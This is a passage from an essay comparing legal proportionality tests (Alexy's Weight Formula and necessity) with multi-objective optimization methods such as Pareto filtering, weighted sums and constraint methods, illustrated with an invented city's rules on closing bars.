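In the invented city, C dominates D if the scores are exact, but this is uncertain if they are only estimates. Closing the bars in quiet districts might prevent some violence by stopping drinkers from moving there, or cause some by sending everyone into the street at the same hour.

One way to express this doubt is to ask how likely it is that C is at least as good as D on both values:

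P(a(C) ≥ a(D) and r(C) ≥ r(D)).

Suppose each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that it lies within half a point of the truth about two times in three. The estimated gap in freedom is 2 points, four times the standard deviation, so the probability that C is milder is 99.8 percent. But both rules have an estimate of 6 points for violence prevented, so the probability that C prevents at least as much as D is only 50 percent. The probability that C dominates D is therefore also about 50 percent, even though C clearly dominates D if the estimates are taken as exact.

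The result now depends on who bears the doubt. If "sure" means 95 percent and we ignore the small doubt about freedom, the rules work out as follows.

| Rule of proof | Citywide closing (D) fails if C's estimate for violence prevented is |
|---|---|
| The challenger must be sure that C works at least as well | 7.2 points or more |
| The likelier answer wins, and a tie counts against the state | 6 points or more |
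| The state must be sure that C works less well | above 4.8 points |

With C at 6 points, the challenger loses under the top rule and wins under the other two. When the challenger must be sure, a milder measure has to look 1.2 points better than the one under review. When the state must be sure, the rule works like a tolerance of about 1.2 points, since an alternative can look worse by almost that much and still win. Even the exemption drawn by lot (H), estimated at 5 points, would then defeat D. German judges do not use percentages, but they require equal effectiveness to be clearly established, which resembles the top rule.

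Better evidence narrows the gap between these rules. C and D close the same bars in the violent streets, so a mistake about the effect of those closures affects both estimates alike. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the 1.2 points shrink to about 0.4. The main remaining uncertainty is how much closing the quiet bars adds, which the council could find out by trying C first. It has little incentive to do so if the burden of proof lets the state win whenever the facts are unclear.

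### Value judgments in the inputs

Two judges who agree on the city's scores must agree that C dominates D, however differently they value safety and freedom. But choosing what to compare involves value judgments. Borowski describes the legislature's "end-setting discretion", its power to turn a possible reason for limiting a right into an actual one by adopting it as an end. So a political decision partly determines which values are on the list, and judges make further value judgments when they decide whether an aim is legitimate and how broadly to describe it. In the South African case, the judges' view of what the constitution demanded affected which punishments they regarded as feasible.

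The choice of a standard of proof also depends on whether it is worse to close quiet bars needlessly or to leave people to get hurt. Under Alexy's second law of balancing, the more heavily an interference with a right weighs, the more certain its premises must be. If a judge uses this rule to decide how sure the state must be that C is less effective, she has to assess the severity of the interference before she can apply the filter.

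A judge who makes such choices is not yet balancing safety against freedom, because she can decide who should bear the doubt without deciding how much added safety would justify closing a bar. A court can fix such rules in advance for all cases, which leaves judges less room to favor one side, as long as they don't change a rule when they see which law it would strike down.

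## Computing the frontier before choosing weights

Once people have settled the aim, the options and the estimates, finding the Pareto frontier takes only arithmetic. Choosing an option from it takes a judgment about how much each value matters, which people often express as weights. Multi-objective optimization covers both steps. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives examples much like the city council's problem, such as a wind turbine that wears out sooner when it produces more power and a reservoir that is more likely to flood when it stores more water for farmers.

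### Removing the dominated options

The simplest way to find the frontier is to compare each option with the others in turn, discarding it as soon as one dominates it and keeping it if none does. In the invented city, with violence and freedom as the two values, it takes seven comparisons to keep the baseline (A), one to discard the neon ban (F), which A dominates, and three to discard citywide closing (D). Going through the eight options in alphabetical order takes 46 comparisons, against 56 without stopping early.

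Godfrey, Shipley and Gryz (2005), in *Maximal Vector Computation in Large Data Sets*, analyze how much computation this takes for long lists. Comparing n options on k values can take n(n − 1) comparisons of up to k scores each, so a million options could require about a trillion comparisons. The worst case occurs when no option dominates any other, because then no comparison ends the search early.

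Sorting the list first saves much of this work. We rank the city's options by violence prevented, breaking ties by putting the option that leaves more freedom first. The order is E, C, D, G, H, B, A, F. No option can dominate one that ranks above it, so we can go down the list once and keep each option only if it leaves more freedom than every option above it. The freedom scores in this order are 1, 6, 4, 8, 8, 9, 10 and 8, so D, H and F drop out after seven comparisons. With more than two values, tracking a single maximum is no longer enough, but sorting still helps. Godfrey and colleagues' method, which also sorts, needs work proportional to n on average when the scores are random and independent, but its worst case still grows with the square of n.

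Engineers call this step Pareto filtering. In an MIT lecture, de Weck and Willcox prescribe it after a method that spreads points evenly along the frontier, because that method sometimes returns points that are not Pareto-optimal. For a city with eight options, the computation is trivial, and the work is in estimating the sixteen scores.

### When to ask for preferences

Miettinen and Hakanen (2017), in *Why Use Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization in Chemical Process Design?*, sort methods by when the decision maker states her preferences. She can state them at the start, and a program then looks for the option that fits them best. If she cares three times as much about a computer system's speed as about its memory use, she gives speed a weight of 0.75 and memory 0.25. But she may hope for too much or too little, and the result may then disappoint her.

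She can also wait to choose until somebody has computed the frontier, or a representative part of it. This gives her an overview, but she may have to compare many options, and the frontier is easy to draw only when there are two values.

The decision maker can also revise her request after seeing each result. Suppose the council first asks for as much safety as possible and learns that this means a night curfew (E), which leaves 1 point of freedom. It then asks for at least 6 points of prevented violence and gets early closing in the violent streets (C), with 6 points of freedom. To see how much freedom a slightly lower target would preserve, it asks for 5.5 and gets the same rule with an exemption for bars with good records (G), which leaves 8. The council may well stop there without having looked closely at lighting and patrols. According to Miettinen (1998), in *Interactive Methods*, a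 decision maker who works this way does not need a complete set of preferences at the start, because she learns about the problem as she goes. She can also have more confidence in the result.

The weighted sum can be used in more than one of these orders. Miettinen lists it among the methods for producing a frontier, since one can run it with many different weights, and then discusses using it with weights fixed in advance.

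### A weighted sum for the city

Let w be the weight on violence prevented and 1 − w the weight on freedom, with w between 0 and 1. Each option x then gets the score

S(x) = w · a(x) + (1 − w) · r(x),

and the option with the highest score wins. The table gives the scores for four values of w.

| Option | Violence prevented | Freedom kept | w = 0.1 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
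| A: no new rule | 0 | 10 | **9.00** | 7.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| B: lighting and patrols | 4 | 9 | 8.50 | **7.50** | 6.50 | 5.00 |
| C: early closing in violent streets | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| D: early closing citywide | 6 | 4 | 4.20 | 4.60 | 5.00 | 5.60 |
| E: night curfew | 9 | 1 | 1.80 | 3.40 | 5.00 | **7.40** |
| F: ban on neon signs | 0 | 8 | 7.20 | 5.60 | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| G: as C, with bars of good record exempt | 5.8 | 8 | 7.78 | 7.34 | **6.90** | 6.24 |
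| H: as G, exemptions drawn by lot | 5 | 8 | 7.70 | 7.10 | 6.50 | 5.60 |

The winner changes where the top two scores are equal. A and B tie when 10(1 − w) = 4w + 9(1 − w), which gives w = 0.2. B and G tie at about 0.357, and G and E at about 0.686. So A wins below 0.2, B between 0.2 and 0.357, G between 0.357 and 0.686, and E above 0.686.

The weights are hard to set sensibly. A council that thinks violence matters twice as much as freedom would choose w = 2/3, which selects G, but rounding w to 0.7 selects a curfew instead. Miettinen and Hakanen warn that weights affect the result indirectly, so people end up guessing which weights will produce a result they like.

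The scale of the scores also affects which option the weights select. Equal weights select G because both scores run from 0 to 10. If the police scored violence from 0 to 100 and nobody adjusted the weights, E would score 45.5 and G 33. Chen and Li (2022), in *The Weights can be Harmful*, compared four ways of putting scores on a common scale for software design problems and found that none was best in general. Rescaling does not change which options pass the Pareto filter.

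Weighting can even select the option that is worst on the value with the largest weight, as in an example about choosing a spouse that Miettinen and Hakanen mention. This can happen when several values rise and fall together. Suppose the council splits freedom into five scores, for owners, staff, drinkers, musicians and taxi drivers, and each option's five scores are equal. If the council gives violence a weight of 0.19 and each freedom score 0.162, violence has the largest weight, but the freedom scores together have 0.81, so A wins and the city does nothing about violence.

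### Why no weight selects C

C is on the frontier but does not win at any weight. A point of prevented violence adds w to the score and a point of freedom adds 1 − w, so someone with weight w will give up at most w/(1 − w) points of freedom to prevent one more point of violence. To show why C loses, the next table lists the points of freedom lost per point of violence prevented at each step along the frontier.

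| Step | Extra violence prevented | Freedom lost | Freedom lost per point of violence prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B to G | 1.8 | 1 | 0.56 |
| G to C | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| C to E | 3 | 5 | 1.67 |
| G to E, skipping C | 3.2 | 7 | 2.19 |

Anyone who prefers C to G must be willing to give up 10 points of freedom to prevent one more point of violence. Moving from C to E gives up only 1.67 points of freedom per point of violence prevented, so the same person will prefer E to C. A weighted sum uses the same exchange rate everywhere, so it can't rank C first, because the rate would have to be both above 10 and below 1.67.

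Plotting violence prevented on the horizontal axis and freedom on the vertical axis shows the same reason. All points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on w. The winner is the last option this line touches as it moves outward, toward more of both values. Where violence prevented is 6, the line from G to E is at a height of about 7.56. C is at a height of only 6, so a line moving outward through C always reaches G or E afterwards. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gives a geometrical argument that, in general, weighted sums reach every part of a frontier only if it is convex, which here means that it bulges outward without dents. Developers who train language models on a weighted sum of several scores face the same limit.

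An option below such a line is worse than some mixture of other options. If the city had a curfew one night in sixteen and applied G on the other fifteen, it would prevent 6 points of violence on average, as C does, but leave 7.56 points of freedom instead of C's 6. Hayes and colleagues note that if mixtures are allowed, the options that win for some weights are enough to construct the whole frontier. Here those options are A, B, G and E.

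Whether a mixture is acceptable depends on what people care about. Averages may suit a bar owner who lives on a year's takings, but as Hayes and colleagues point out, they suit a patient badly, because she has one illness and would object to a doctor who chose her medicine at random. If a judge counted the mixture as an available alternative, C would fail the necessity test, since the mixture is milder and just as effective. But the judge would have reason to hesitate, because the mixture's curfew would confine residents at home while C restricts only bars, so some people would be worse off under the mixture.

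### Scoring by the largest shortfall

Someone who does want C can get it with a different score. Take the best result that any option achieves on each value, which is 9 for violence prevented and 10 for freedom. Optimizers call this combination, which no single option achieves, the ideal point. For each option, measure how far it falls short of the ideal on each value, multiply each shortfall by a weight, and keep only the larger product:

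T(x) = max{ (4/7) · (9 − a(x)), (3/7) · (10 − r(x)) }.

The option with the smallest T wins. T is a weighted Chebyshev score, here with a weight of 4/7 on violence and 3/7 on freedom.

| Option | Weighted shortfall in violence prevented | Weighted shortfall in freedom | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.14 | 0 | 5.14 |
| B | 2.86 | 0.43 | 2.86 |
| C | 1.71 | 1.71 | **1.71** |
| E | 0 | 3.86 | 3.86 |
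| G | 1.83 | 0.86 | 1.83 |

C wins narrowly because G falls slightly further short on safety. G leaves 2 more points of freedom, but this makes no difference because only the worst shortfall counts. Few people would accept that for bars. The score makes more sense where success on one value cannot make up for a serious failure on another, as when a bridge must be both strong enough and stable enough.

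The Chebyshev score can also be the same for a dominated option and a better one. With weights of 0.7 on violence and 0.3 on freedom, C and D tie at 2.1, although D closes the bars in quiet districts without reducing violence any further. Anyone who uses this score must still check the winner for dominance or break ties in some other way.

Two people can agree that violence matters slightly more than freedom and still choose differently because they combine the scores differently. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) compares weighted sums with three other kinds of score, including the family that contains the Chebyshev score, on one convex and one concave frontier. The formula affects which compromise is chosen, what the weights mean and whether points on the dented parts of a frontier can be chosen.

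### Fixing the level of the aim

The *constraint method* needs no weights at all. It fixes a minimum level L for one value and then looks for the option that does best on the other. In the city, this means choosing how much violence to prevent and then minimizing the loss of freedom:

*Among the options with a(x) ≥ L, choose the one with the highest r(x).*

The answer is A at L = 0, B for levels above 0 and up to 4, then G up to 5.8, C up to 6 and E up to 9. The method reaches every option on the frontier, including C. *Multiobjective Optimization*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, recommends it over the weighted sum partly for this reason and partly because a level is easier to choose than a weight. A council can discuss whether to aim for 6 points of prevented violence, but few councillors could defend a weight of 0.6.

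Strict necessity applies this method with L set to the level that the measure under review achieves, so a measure m is necessary exactly when it solves the problem above for L = a(m). Any third value, such as public money, adds another minimum level that solutions must meet.

A necessity test takes the legislature's chosen level of achievement as given, whereas computing a frontier shows what must be given up at every level. The constraint method therefore describes the judges' task better than a search for the frontier, which Alexy's phrase "Pareto-optimality" suggests.

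It also accounts for the lottery (H), which passes the necessity test although G dominates it. At L = 5, G and H tie with 8 points of freedom, and the method may return either. According to Miettinen and Hakanen, an option is Pareto-optimal exactly when it solves the constraint problem for every choice of value to optimize, with the other levels set at what the option itself achieves. This condition excludes H, which solves the problem when freedom is optimized but not when violence prevented is. The necessity test checks only the first case.

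Miettinen and Hakanen point out that the method will never find a promising option that lies just below the minimum, a drawback lawyers will recognize. With L = 6, G is such an option. Their remedy is to let the decision maker try other levels, whereas a court that applies strict necessity compares C with G only at the balancing stage.

### When the filter is unnecessary

Someone who knows exactly how much each value is worth does not need the filter. Suppose x has the highest weighted sum of all the options, and every weight wᵢ is greater than 0. Suppose also that some available option y dominates x. Then

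S(y) − S(x) = w₁(y₁ − x₁) + w₂(y₂ − x₂) + … + wₙ(yₙ − xₙ).

Because y dominates x, no term is negative and at least one is positive. S(y) is therefore greater than S(x), which contradicts the assumption that x has the highest score. So no available option dominates the winner.

The weights must all be positive. If the curfew were unavailable and the council gave freedom a weight of 0, C and D would tie at 6, and the council might choose D even though C dominates it. The argument that works for positive weights also works for any score that rises whenever one value improves and the others stay the same.

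The proof also assumes that the comparison includes every option. A judge who weighs a measure only against doing nothing can uphold a dominated measure, such as citywide closing (D), even if her weights are exact. A separate necessity test prevents this mistake if somebody proposes C.

The proof is even less informative when the options are not listed in advance and must be found. Chen and Li studied such cases in software engineering, where a program may have too many possible configurations to test them all. They made 604 comparisons across 38 systems and projects, each with known weights. One kind of search looked directly for the highest weighted score, while the other looked for the whole frontier and applied the weights at the end. Given enough tests, the frontier search found a significantly better solution in up to 77 percent of cases, judged by the same weights. The weighted search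 reached a given quality with less work at first, so it remains useful when only a few configurations can be tested.

Chen and Li explain the result with five invented candidates, where a lower score is better. The candidate with the worst weighted score, 5.25, is the closest to the best solution that exists. A weighted search is likely to discard it. A search for the frontier keeps it, because no other candidate dominates it, and can then improve it. A council drafting new rules is also searching, and a draft it rejects may be one amendment away from the best rule. But the evidence comes from programs that try thousands of candidates, while a drafting committee considers a handful.

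### Reasons to look at the frontier first

If the list of options and the weights are fixed, computing the frontier first cannot change which option wins. The argument for computing it first must therefore depend on how it helps the people who choose the weights.

One reason to compute the frontier first is that councillors disagree about the weights. The winner under any positive weighting is on the frontier, so they can drop D, F and H before they argue about anything else. This helps a little, but sometimes they can do better without the frontier. If one councillor would set w at 0.3, another at 0.5 and a third at 0.65, their winners are B, G and G, which leaves two options to discuss instead of five. Hayes and colleagues advise against computing the full frontier by default because it is typically too large, especially when many values count. They would use whatever is known about people's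 preferences to shorten the list. The full frontier is most useful when nobody can state even a range of weights, or when people's preferences do not fit a weighted sum.

Another reason is that the people who understand the options are often not the people who should decide. An engineer who programs a reservoir's gates by setting a penalty for floods has to guess what the government wants and how the gates will respond to the penalty. Hayes and colleagues object that this gives engineers a decision that belongs to others. If the engineer presents the possible policies with their effects on floods, farming and power generation, the government can choose. In the city example, the police could estimate the violence and leave the councillors to decide how much freedom to give up.

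This separation is only partial, since an expert who reduces the interests of a hundred bar owners to one score for freedom has already made a judgment about fairness. Hayes and colleagues give an example of how deciders can catch such problems. Suppose a program controls traffic using a single pollution score, and a map of the results shows bad air around a school. The deciders can then add a separate score for places like schools and compute the options again. They might have missed the problem if they had seen only one winning policy and its total score.

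Separate scores also make a decision easier to explain and criticize. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has broken a vase. If its owner asked why it did not swerve, a robot with a single score could say only that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451. With separate scores, it could say that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5 percent. The owner could then dispute the estimate, or accept it and reply that a bumped dog matters less than a broken vase.

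Finally, the frontier shows what the council would give up with each choice. A council that settled on w = 0.6 in advance would get only G, without learning how much freedom it would have to give up for a little more safety, or that a slightly higher weight would have produced a curfew. After an election, a new council could choose again from the same frontier without asking the police to start over.

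*Multiobjective Optimization* objects that anyone who picks one design has indirectly chosen a single objective. This is right if it means that the choice reveals something about the chooser's priorities. But a council can pick G without agreeing on an exact weight, because it need only hold that a point of prevented violence is worth between 0.56 and 2.19 points of freedom.

### Fitting the weights to a favorite

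Seeing the frontier before choosing weights also makes it easier to cheat, even without meaning to. A councillor who is friendly with the bar owners can see that B wins at w = 0.3 and claim that 0.3 has always reflected her principles. A colleague who wants a curfew can say the same of 0.7. Each of A, B, G and E wins under some weighting, and C wins under a Chebyshev score.

Experiments on hiring suggest that the danger is real. In the three studies in *Constructed Criteria*, participants assigned male and female applicants to jobs associated with one gender. They redefined the job's requirements to match whatever credentials the applicant of the desired gender happened to have, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's gender. Councillors choosing weights for a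 policy face a different task and have to answer to voters and opponents. But they also have stronger loyalties than participants in an experiment, and a weight is easier to adjust unnoticed than a job description.

Fixing exact weights in advance would prevent this, but guessing the weights can lead to errors, such as a curfew that results from rounding. A rough commitment may be enough. If the councillors agreed beforehand that a point of prevented violence is worth between 1 and 2 points of freedom, G would win throughout that range, and they could look at the frontier without being able to exploit it. If their range ran from 1 to 3, they would have to choose between G and E, and could argue about that with the trade-offs in front of them. Another safeguard is to show the councillors the scores without the names of the options, as the experimenters withheld the applicant's gender. This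 would work badly in a small city, since anyone can guess which option leaves 1 point of freedom.

The constraint method is open to the same abuse, and so is the necessity test, because the court takes the level of protection from the measure itself. A council that wants to close the well-run bars for some other reason can adopt C and claim that it was always aiming for 6 points, which rules out G as an alternative. If the council had voted for a target before anyone proposed a rule, a judge would have more reason to believe that the last 0.2 points mattered to it.

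## Weighing the options that remain

Five of the invented city's measures pass the necessity test: lighting and patrols (B), early closing in the violent streets (C), the night curfew (E) and the two rules that exempt some bars (G and H). Each provides some safety that no milder option provides, so a judge has to ask whether that safety justifies the loss of freedom. Under Alexy's Law of Balancing, the more a measure sets back one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other, so a minor gain can never justify a severe restriction of a right.

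The Weight Formula puts the rule into arithmetic:

Wᵢ,ⱼ = (Iᵢ · Wᵢ · Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ · Wⱼ · Rⱼ).

Here i stands for the right and j for the principle that competes with it, such as the protection of life.

- Iᵢ is the severity of the interference with the right. Iⱼ is how severely the competing principle would suffer if the state left the right alone, which amounts to the importance of the measure for its aim.
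- Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the abstract weights of the two principles, meaning their importance apart from the case.
- Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the reliability of the factual assumptions about what the measure does to each principle.
- Wᵢ,ⱼ is the concrete weight of the right relative to the competing principle in this case.

If Wᵢ,ⱼ is greater than 1, the right prevails and the measure is unconstitutional, and if it is less than 1, the competing principle prevails. Alexy grades severity as light, moderate or serious and scores these as 1, 2 and 4. He chose numbers that double because he thinks a principle should gain weight faster than the interference with it grows, and he offers this as an answer to critics who say his theory weakens rights.

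A value of exactly 1 is a stalemate, in which the state may adopt the measure or not. This discretion matters to Alexy because other critics accuse him of letting the constitution decide every political question.

### Two insults in a magazine

His main example is a 1992 decision of the Federal Constitutional Court. The satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic reserve officer, who had successfully served a period of active duty, a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court in Düsseldorf ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks in damages, and the magazine complained that this violated its freedom of expression.

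The constitutional judges treated the award as a serious interference with freedom of expression (Iᵢ = 4), mainly because it might discourage the magazine's staff from working as before. They then assessed the harm to the officer separately for each insult.

*Titanic* had given several people joke birth names, so "born murderer" was closer to "née Murderer" than to an accusation. The judges considered the harm moderate at most and perhaps light. If the abstract weights and the reliability are equal on both sides, they cancel, and the formula gives 4/2 = 2 or 4/1 = 4. Freedom of expression therefore prevailed, and the damages for this insult were unconstitutional. The judges found it humiliating and disrespectful to call a severely disabled man a cripple in public, and they considered this harm serious. The formula then gives 4/4 = 1, and the damages for the second insult stood.

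The result depends on how one grades the damages. If 12,000 marks were only a moderate interference, "born murderer" would produce a stalemate too (2/2 = 1), and the officer could have kept the whole award. One can reasonably doubt that a single payment of this size seriously burdens a widely read magazine. The judges answered that the payment would affect what the magazine dared to print next, and the formula adds nothing to that argument.

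Petersen points out that this was a dispute between private parties. He cites Stephen Gardbaum's observation that in such disputes courts usually balance without first testing suitability and necessity. The stalemate therefore gave discretion to the court in Düsseldorf, not to a legislature.

### Grading the city's options

To apply the formula to the city, let the loss of freedom be 10 minus the freedom score. Suppose a judge grades scores of 1 to 3 as light, 4 to 6 as moderate and 7 to 10 as serious, for both the loss of freedom and the violence prevented. For comparison, the table includes citywide closing (D), which fails the necessity test.

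| Option | Violence prevented | Freedom lost | Concrete weight of freedom, equal abstract weights | Concrete weight if freedom counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: lighting and patrols | 4 (moderate) | 1 (light) | 1/2 | 1 |
| C: early closing in violent streets | 6 (moderate) | 4 (moderate) | 1 | 2 |
| D: early closing citywide | 6 (moderate) | 6 (moderate) | 1 | 2 |
| E: night curfew | 9 (serious) | 9 (serious) | 1 | 2 |
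| G: as C, with bars of good record exempt | 5.8 (moderate) | 2 (light) | 1/2 | 1 |
| H: as G, exemptions drawn by lot | 5 (moderate) | 2 (light) | 1/2 | 1 |

With equal abstract weights, no measure has a value above 1, so all six pass. Balancing, like the earlier stages, can rule measures out but does not pick a winner. Choosing the measure with the lowest value would not settle the choice, because B, G and H tie at 1/2 even though G dominates H.

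Citywide closing, like C, passes at a stalemate because losses of 4 and 6 are both graded moderate. Only the necessity test rules out citywide closing. The judge would not need that test if she compared every option using exact positive weights, but with only three grades she needs it to catch an unnecessary loss of freedom that is too small to change a grade.

The curfew also passes, although it leaves only 1 point of freedom. A judge who finds this unacceptable could argue that freedom has a greater abstract weight than safety. If freedom has twice the weight, C, D and E fail, while B, G and H reach a stalemate and pass. But violence threatens life and bodily integrity, so giving freedom more weight would be hard to defend. She might do better to question the forecasts. If the estimates of prevented violence are half as reliable as those of lost freedom, the values are those in the last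 column, and the curfew fails because the council does not know enough.

### Do the numbers mean anything?

Petersen objects that "light", "moderate" and "serious" only rank interferences. We can say that a moderate interference is worse than a light one, but not that it is twice as bad, so we cannot multiply or divide the grades. He considers the numbers 1, 2 and 4 arbitrary and says that 1, 10 and 15 would give different results.

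This objection doesn't matter when the abstract weights and the reliability are equal. The result then depends only on which side has the higher grade, so any rising numbers would give the same verdicts in the *Titanic* case. The objection matters when the other factors differ, for example when a measure interferes seriously with a right and is moderately important for an aim that has twice the right's abstract weight.

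| Numbers for light, moderate, serious | Concrete weight of the right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 4/(2 · 2) = 1 | Stalemate |
| 1, 10, 15 | 15/(10 · 2) = 0.75 | The aim prevails |
| 1, 3, 9 | 9/(3 · 2) = 1.5 | The right prevails |

Alexy thinks the weight should rise faster as interference becomes more severe, so he has a reason to reject 1, 10 and 15, where the step from moderate to serious is smaller than the step from light to moderate. But this gives him no reason to prefer doubling to tripling. In cases like this one, Petersen seems right that the arithmetic creates a "false illusion of rationality". He adds that he is criticizing the formula, not balancing as such.

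### What each stage has to compare

A judge needs much less information to apply the Pareto filter than to balance values. Sartor's *The Logic of Proportionality* gives the example of extending copyright from seventy to ninety years after the author's death. If both terms give people the same incentive to write but the shorter one does more to spread knowledge, the extension is Pareto-inferior to keeping the seventy-year term. A judge can conclude this from the direction of each effect alone.

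Balancing requires comparing values with one another. In Sartor's account, a judge must estimate how large the change in each value is as a share of the most the state could achieve, how much that share matters, and how important the value is compared with the others. She then adds up the gains and losses. He presents this as a generalization of the Weight Formula, because the losses divided by the gains exceed 1 exactly when the sum is negative. So a judge who uses the formula relies on an exchange rate between freedom and safety, much like the council's weight w, even if she never writes it down.

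### Values without a common unit

Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. If freedom and safety are incommensurable, it seems nobody can say whether 4 points of one outweigh 6 points of the other. Petersen traces this objection to weighing to Bernhard Schlink's 1976 book. Tsakyrakis, in *Total Freedom*, compares supporters of proportionality with utilitarians, who have long tried and failed to find a single measure for everything people care about.

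Alexy replies that judges compare freedom with safety only indirectly, by how serious the loss of each is from the point of view of the constitution, which is the same for both. He writes that incommensurability from that point of view is "nothing other than disagreement". Critics answer that the formula gives judges no method for grading these losses. He agrees, but sees nothing irrational in this, because each grade stands for a claim that the judge must support by argument. In a 2006 decision, the judges' argument about the severity of the interference takes up ten pages.

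The reply explains how judges can argue about grades, but not why a serious loss of freedom equals a serious loss of safety. A judge who grades both as serious has already compared them, and the formula only records her comparison. The city's stalemates suggest that the grades do not measure exact amounts. If a stalemate meant that a measure's gain and loss were exactly equal, C and D could not both be stalemates, because they prevent the same amount of violence and D restricts freedom more. So a stalemate can mean only that neither side is clearly weightier. That is still a good reason for a court to leave the decision to the legislature, and somebody who believes that the values are incommensurable could accept that reason.

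Sartor defends balancing with evidence from psychology. People compare lengths without a ruler and choose a car by weighing design, performance and cost without numbers. Experiments indicate that rats and pigeons can add and divide durations and quantities of food. He concludes that judges, too, can process rough magnitudes, including the importance of effects on different values. The evidence is strong for durations and distances, which have a true size against which an estimate can be checked, but weaker for privacy and security, because two judges may have equally clear and opposite impressions of which matters more. Sartor admits that he has no full account of how their impressions would converge, but notes that people can often agree on a range of weights and that this may be enough.

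More usefully, he argues that a judge can check whether her weighings are consistent without measuring the values in a common unit. Suppose a court rejected a law that stored people's DNA for ten years, on the ground that the loss of privacy outweighed the gain in security. If storing it for twenty years increases the loss by a larger proportion than the gain, no weights consistent with that ruling can justify twenty years.

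The same reasoning works in the city, provided that the scores measure how much each change matters and do not merely rank the options. Moving from C to the curfew multiplies the loss of freedom by 2.25 (from 4 to 9) but the violence prevented by only 1.5 (from 6 to 9). A judge who strikes down C at the balancing stage must therefore strike down the curfew too, however much she values freedom. She may still uphold G, which causes half the loss of freedom that C does and prevents almost as much violence.

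Petersen points out that people choose between incommensurable values all the time. A state that regulates abortion has to choose between the embryo's right to life and the woman's right to control her own body, even if nothing measures both. Critics of balancing accept this but want an elected legislature to make the choice, so the dispute is about who should decide. For Petersen, the difficult case is therefore when a court strikes down a law, because the court's judgment about the values then overrides parliament's. The necessity test largely avoids this problem because it leaves the level of protection to the legislature.

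### Alternatives to optimization

Some critics object to the idea that rights should be optimized. Ralf Poscher suggests that a constitution might instead prohibit only gross disproportionality, or guarantee a minimum of each right. Alexy replies that a ban on gross disproportionality is still optimization, with extra discretion for the legislature. He rejects the guaranteed minimum because it would allow serious interference with a right for unimportant reasons, as long as the minimum remained intact.

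The filter doesn't follow from a guaranteed minimum. If the constitution guaranteed bar owners 3 points of freedom, citywide closing would satisfy the guarantee by leaving them 4, even though C would prevent as much violence and leave them 6. People who prefer a minimum to balancing can still add a ban on needless restrictions, but they need a separate argument for it.

Matthias Jestaedt and others argue that rights are principles only where the framers of a constitution made them so. Alexy answers that constitutional rights attempt to turn abstract human rights into law, and that abstract rights inevitably collide. He adds that the freedom to choose a profession, like the freedom of science, would protect too much if read literally, since people who had never passed a law examination could demand admission to the bar. This example shows that some weighing behind the text is hard to avoid,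 but not that every constitution requires judges to optimize. If Jestaedt is right, the filter binds judges only where the law provides for it, as the EU Charter does.

Möller's claim that a right requires the correct extent of protection, rather than the greatest possible, damages the theory more than the filter. Alexy responds to it for balancing as well as for suitability. On balancing, he says that a serious interference for an unimportant reason cannot be correct, so anyone looking for the correct extent must compare how severely each side would suffer. The comparison is plausible as a constraint, but his argument doesn't show that it determines the correct extent.

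Möller distinguishes weighing interests on a scale from balancing in the looser sense of making a moral argument about which interest has priority. Such an argument can explain why a state may not kill one person to save five. On his account, the suitability and necessity stages establish that the right and the aim really conflict, and a moral argument then decides between them. This does not require the premise that rights are amounts to maximize.

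### Rights and total freedom

Tsakyrakis is the hardest critic to accommodate, because he rejects the proportionality test as a whole. He thinks its defenders value "total freedom", the power to do whatever one wishes. On that view, feeding pigeons in a public square raises a question of rights, as torture does, and judges could review almost any policy, including parking fines. He thinks rights protect something narrower, a person's dignity, by excluding certain reasons for restricting people, such as contempt for how they live.

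He borrows from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin the example of a ban on driving uptown on Lexington Avenue in New York. Suppose new research shows that traffic would flow better if the city banned driving downtown instead. Tsakyrakis says that nobody would call the old rule a violation of human rights, because it offended nobody's dignity. This is convincing, but the old rule also passes the necessity test. The reversed rule serves traffic better and restricts drivers just as much, so it dominates the old one without being milder, as G dominates H. His example would need a ban that did nothing for traffic, like the shooting test that did nothing for falconry. He would presumably call such a rule foolish and leave it to the legislature. German judges would strike it down, which seems reasonable because a driver can be entitled to a reason for a restriction even if nobody has insulted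 her.

Tsakyrakis makes a stronger case with the British army's dismissal of gay soldiers. The European Court of Human Rights doubted a report that predicted problems if gay soldiers served openly. If the judges had decided the case by comparing dismissal with a code of conduct, he argues, the soldiers' rights would have depended on evidence about morale, and the judges would have had to take seriously a proposal for separate gay units. He thinks they instead decided it by refusing to count prejudice as a reason. But they did not say so plainly, and in a later case the Court accepted France's refusal to let a gay man adopt, pointing out that scientists disagreed about the effects on children.

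Alexy would treat an excluded reason as a principle with an abstract weight of zero, and an absolute prohibition as one with infinite weight. He denies that the formula replaces moral argument, since nobody could have graded the word "cripple" without one. Tsakyrakis replies that the formula then hides the moral argument in a measurement whose unit nobody can name. A weight of zero records the exclusion correctly, but a judge needs a moral argument to arrive at it, and the formula does not supply one.

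The Pareto filter cannot determine which values should count, so any exclusion has to come before it. If the comfort of soldiers who dislike gay colleagues is on the list of values, a code of conduct does not dominate dismissal, because dismissal is better for their comfort. If a judge removes their comfort from the list, the code dominates, provided it protects fighting power as well as dismissal does. Mattias Kumm would make this exclusion when judges ask whether the aim is legitimate. Tsakyrakis objects that a demanding inquiry at that stage leaves little for the later stages to do. This may be true of the army case, but the ban on puffed-rice sweets had a legitimate aim and still failed the necessity test.

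The filter can even help a critic who cares only about the state's reasons. If a government keeps a restriction after somebody has shown it a milder measure that works as well and costs no more, the declared aim does not explain its choice. The government may be slow or stubborn, or it may have a reason it would rather not state.

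## Searching for less discriminatory algorithms

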